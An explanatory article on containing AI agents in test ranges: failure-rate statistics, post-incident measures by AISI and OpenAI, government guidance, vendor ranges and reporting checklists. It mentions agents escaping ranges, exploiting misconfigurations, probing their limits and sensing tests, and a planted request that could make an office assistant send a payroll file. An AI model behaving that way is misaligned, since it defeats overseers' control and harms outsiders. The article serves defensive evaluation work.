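A script tries only the escape routes that somebody thought of, so before the main test the tester can ask people or another AI agent to break out of the range. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend both, but they recommend AI agents only where an agent that exceeded its instructions couldn't harm critical systems.

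### Why clean pilot runs prove little

A tester might instead run the assistant 100 times, see no trouble and conclude that the range is safe. That conclusion would be wrong if trouble is rare. If a fraction *p* of runs goes wrong, and runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent fails in 1 of every 10,000 runs on average, a tester who does 100 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. The tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

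| True rate of failure | Chance that 100 runs reveal it | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | More than 99.9% | 35 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 23,500 | 0.4% | About 70,000 |

The top row is roughly the rate in AISI's July runs, and the bottom row is the rate in Anthropic's first search. A short pilot would probably have revealed the problem at AISI but almost certainly missed it at Anthropic.

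If each run takes 15 minutes and each reset takes three, 30,000 runs take 9,000 hours, or more than five weeks on ten copies of the range. Few testers will do this before a test, but a large test can easily include a comparable number of runs. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tester who sees 100 clean pilot runs and then starts 10,000 more has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

Real pilots provide even weaker evidence. The formula assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the monitor catches only half of them, the tester needs twice as many runs. Pilot runs are also often short, but Irregular found that its incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run.

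Checking the barriers directly takes much less work than running agents until one gets through. An open internet connection is there in every run, even if agents rarely use it, so a script that tries to load a web page would find it at the first attempt. Irregular's fault was of this kind. Pilot runs are still useful for finding broken tools, unclear prompts and missing web pages, which tend to show up in a large share of runs.

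The same arithmetic applies to the attack itself. If the assistant never sends the payroll file in 100 runs, the true rate at which it would do so could still be as high as 3%, which is enough for an attacker who sends the price list to many firms. AISI has published optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of computing, but a tester looking for rare failures should set a minimum number of runs, because a long series of zeros can look stable.

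### What testers and governments changed in late 2026

After the summer's incidents, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its work. With support from the NCSC, AISI had tightened control over internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. AISI calls these changes the first phase of the work.

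OpenAI went further by removing live internet access when training its most capable models. The models instead search, browse and use applications in an offline, cached version of the web. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three barriers around this environment: sandboxes that limit what the model may do, virtual machines that separate it from the physical computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Since August, OpenAI has required that breaking into one program or service not be enough to reach the internet.

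A builder of the office range can apply the same rule by giving the six machines a virtual network with no route out and putting the gateway's list of permitted addresses on separate equipment. A mistake in one barrier then leaves the other in place.

Rules for training AI models don't automatically apply to testing them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI also considers the live internet unnecessary for "most evaluation", which leaves room for exceptions. Closed environments also tend to keep some connections. After July, OpenAI cut back models' possible routes to the internet but at first kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Testers should count such services as routes out.

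Two governments have published voluntary guidance. The American document, from October 2026, lists ten practices, from preparing technical controls to informing the public. For the range itself, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure, a written scope, a strict list of permitted connections where possible, and a monitored gateway for any traffic that must leave. They advise operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also define a "near-miss" as an event that could easily have become an incident, and recommend that operators set criteria for recognising one. In the office range, an assistant's attempt to reach a blocked address would be an example.

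The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, covers tests in which agents can run code or use credentials, or in which testers have weakened a model's safeguards. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, to issue short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and to practise the emergency shutdown.

All four agree that a tester shouldn't depend on the model's good behaviour. The Australian guidance cautions against relying only on prompts or built-in safeguards, and AISI writes that containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. They also agree on monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system needs about 20% as much computing as the model activity it watches. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to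 rule out a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work. An office-assistant run would be over by then, so this range needs to stop automatically whenever a machine contacts an address that isn't on the list.

The main disagreement is over how much of the internet to keep, and each answer sacrifices some realism:

- AISI still allows internet access if testers can justify it, with finer controls. Agents may lack a tool or website that a real attacker would use, but they can still meet the live web in some tests.
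- OpenAI's cached web contains pages but not the people behind them, so an agent can't open a real account or get a reply from a stranger. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, relaying TechCrunch, notes that nobody yet knows how well training on it compares with training on the open internet.
- The American practices rule out agents that cooperate through unplanned channels or build up accounts and files over many sessions, which real attackers do.
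- Short-lived credentials, which the Australian guidance recommends, prevent a test of an intruder who steals a password and waits a month to use it.

None of these rules restricts the office test much, because the assistant needs only a few websites and its "strangers" are simulated. The same rules would remove almost everything from a test of how well an agent can deceive real people, which is a good reason not to run that test on the live internet.

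Isolation is also easier for one small range than for a company that trains models. UNN quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that physically separating AI data centres from the internet would force research groups to work inside them, and that the security benefit may not justify this. An OpenAI security engineer, whom UNN doesn't name, says that thousands of researchers there constantly create and change environments. A tester with six machines and one design doesn't have this problem, so there is less justification for leaving the range connected to the internet.

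### Ranges for sale

Companies now sell ranges for testing AI agents. Hack The Box introduced its AI Range in December 2025 and has since added an edition for businesses. It scores an agent for a particular job and gives it a pass or fail for each environment, according to Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles*. The company claims that AI developers and government customers use the platform heavily. Cloud Range sells a competing product and promises realistic company networks with licensed software, complex traffic and a "safe and contained" environment, according to Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders*.

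These descriptions come from the vendors, and neither article includes an independent test. Both products are mainly for agents that do security work, so a buyer testing an office assistant would probably still have to build the simulated inbox and colleagues. Before paying, a buyer should ask to see the list of connections that leave the range, to inspect the machines after a failed run, and to try the outbound checks. Irregular was also a specialist supplier, and its customer misunderstood whether the machines were connected to the internet.

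### Range practices to adopt, adapt or leave

| Practice | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to a known state before every run | Adopt | Otherwise one run's changes affect the next |
| New flag for each run | Adopt | Unique salary figures do the same job and reveal leaks between runs |
| Health check that carries out the intended solution | Adopt | Agents can't complain about a broken task, and may go looking elsewhere |
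| Blocking all traffic, then allowing what is necessary | Adopt | Any other outgoing traffic is then a fault, which software can detect without judging intent |
| Assumed breach | Adopt | It saves time, as long as the tester says which stages the test skipped |
| Written scope | Adapt | Agents need clear rules, but the network has to enforce them |
| Simulated internet | Adapt | Include the sites that the task needs, and store all outgoing mail |
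| Simulated users | Adapt | They have to answer questions, so scripted clicking is not enough |
| Emulating a whole network | Adapt | Worth the cost if the agent attacks networks, unnecessary if it only reads mail |
| Reserved names | Adapt | Use them for machines the agent doesn't see, and registered names where it would notice |
| Referees who watch the exercise | Adapt | Software has to stop the run, and people can review doubtful cases afterwards |
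| Background traffic | Leave, unless a defender is part of the test | Nobody in the office range is watching the network |
| A captured flag as the only score | Leave | It hides partial progress and says nothing about harm |
| Effects that referees announce | Leave | A range can safely let the harmful action happen and record it |
| Live internet access for realism | Leave, with rare exceptions | Strangers bear the cost of a mistake, and a reset can't undo it |

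### What a test report should disclose about its range

Readers can only judge how far a result carries over if they know the conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure results say much outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents, brings in more sources of variation. A report on the office assistant should therefore state:

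- which parts of the range were real, emulated or simulated, and which the builder left out;
- where the test started, and which stages of a real attack it skipped;
- every connection that could leave the range, including the one to the model's developer;
- the model's version, its tools, its limits on time and tokens, and which safeguards were on;
- the full prompt, including anything it stated about scope or internet access;
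- how many versions of the hidden request the tester tried, who wrote them, and the results for each;
- how the simulated colleagues behaved, especially when the assistant asked for permission;
- the number of runs, how the tester reset the range between them, and which runs the tester repeated or excluded, with reasons;
- the scoring rule, whether the tester fixed it before seeing results, and the uncertainty of each rate;
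- any sign in the logs that the assistant suspected a test, and the success rate with and without those runs;
- the checks before each run, any that failed, and every incident or near-miss.
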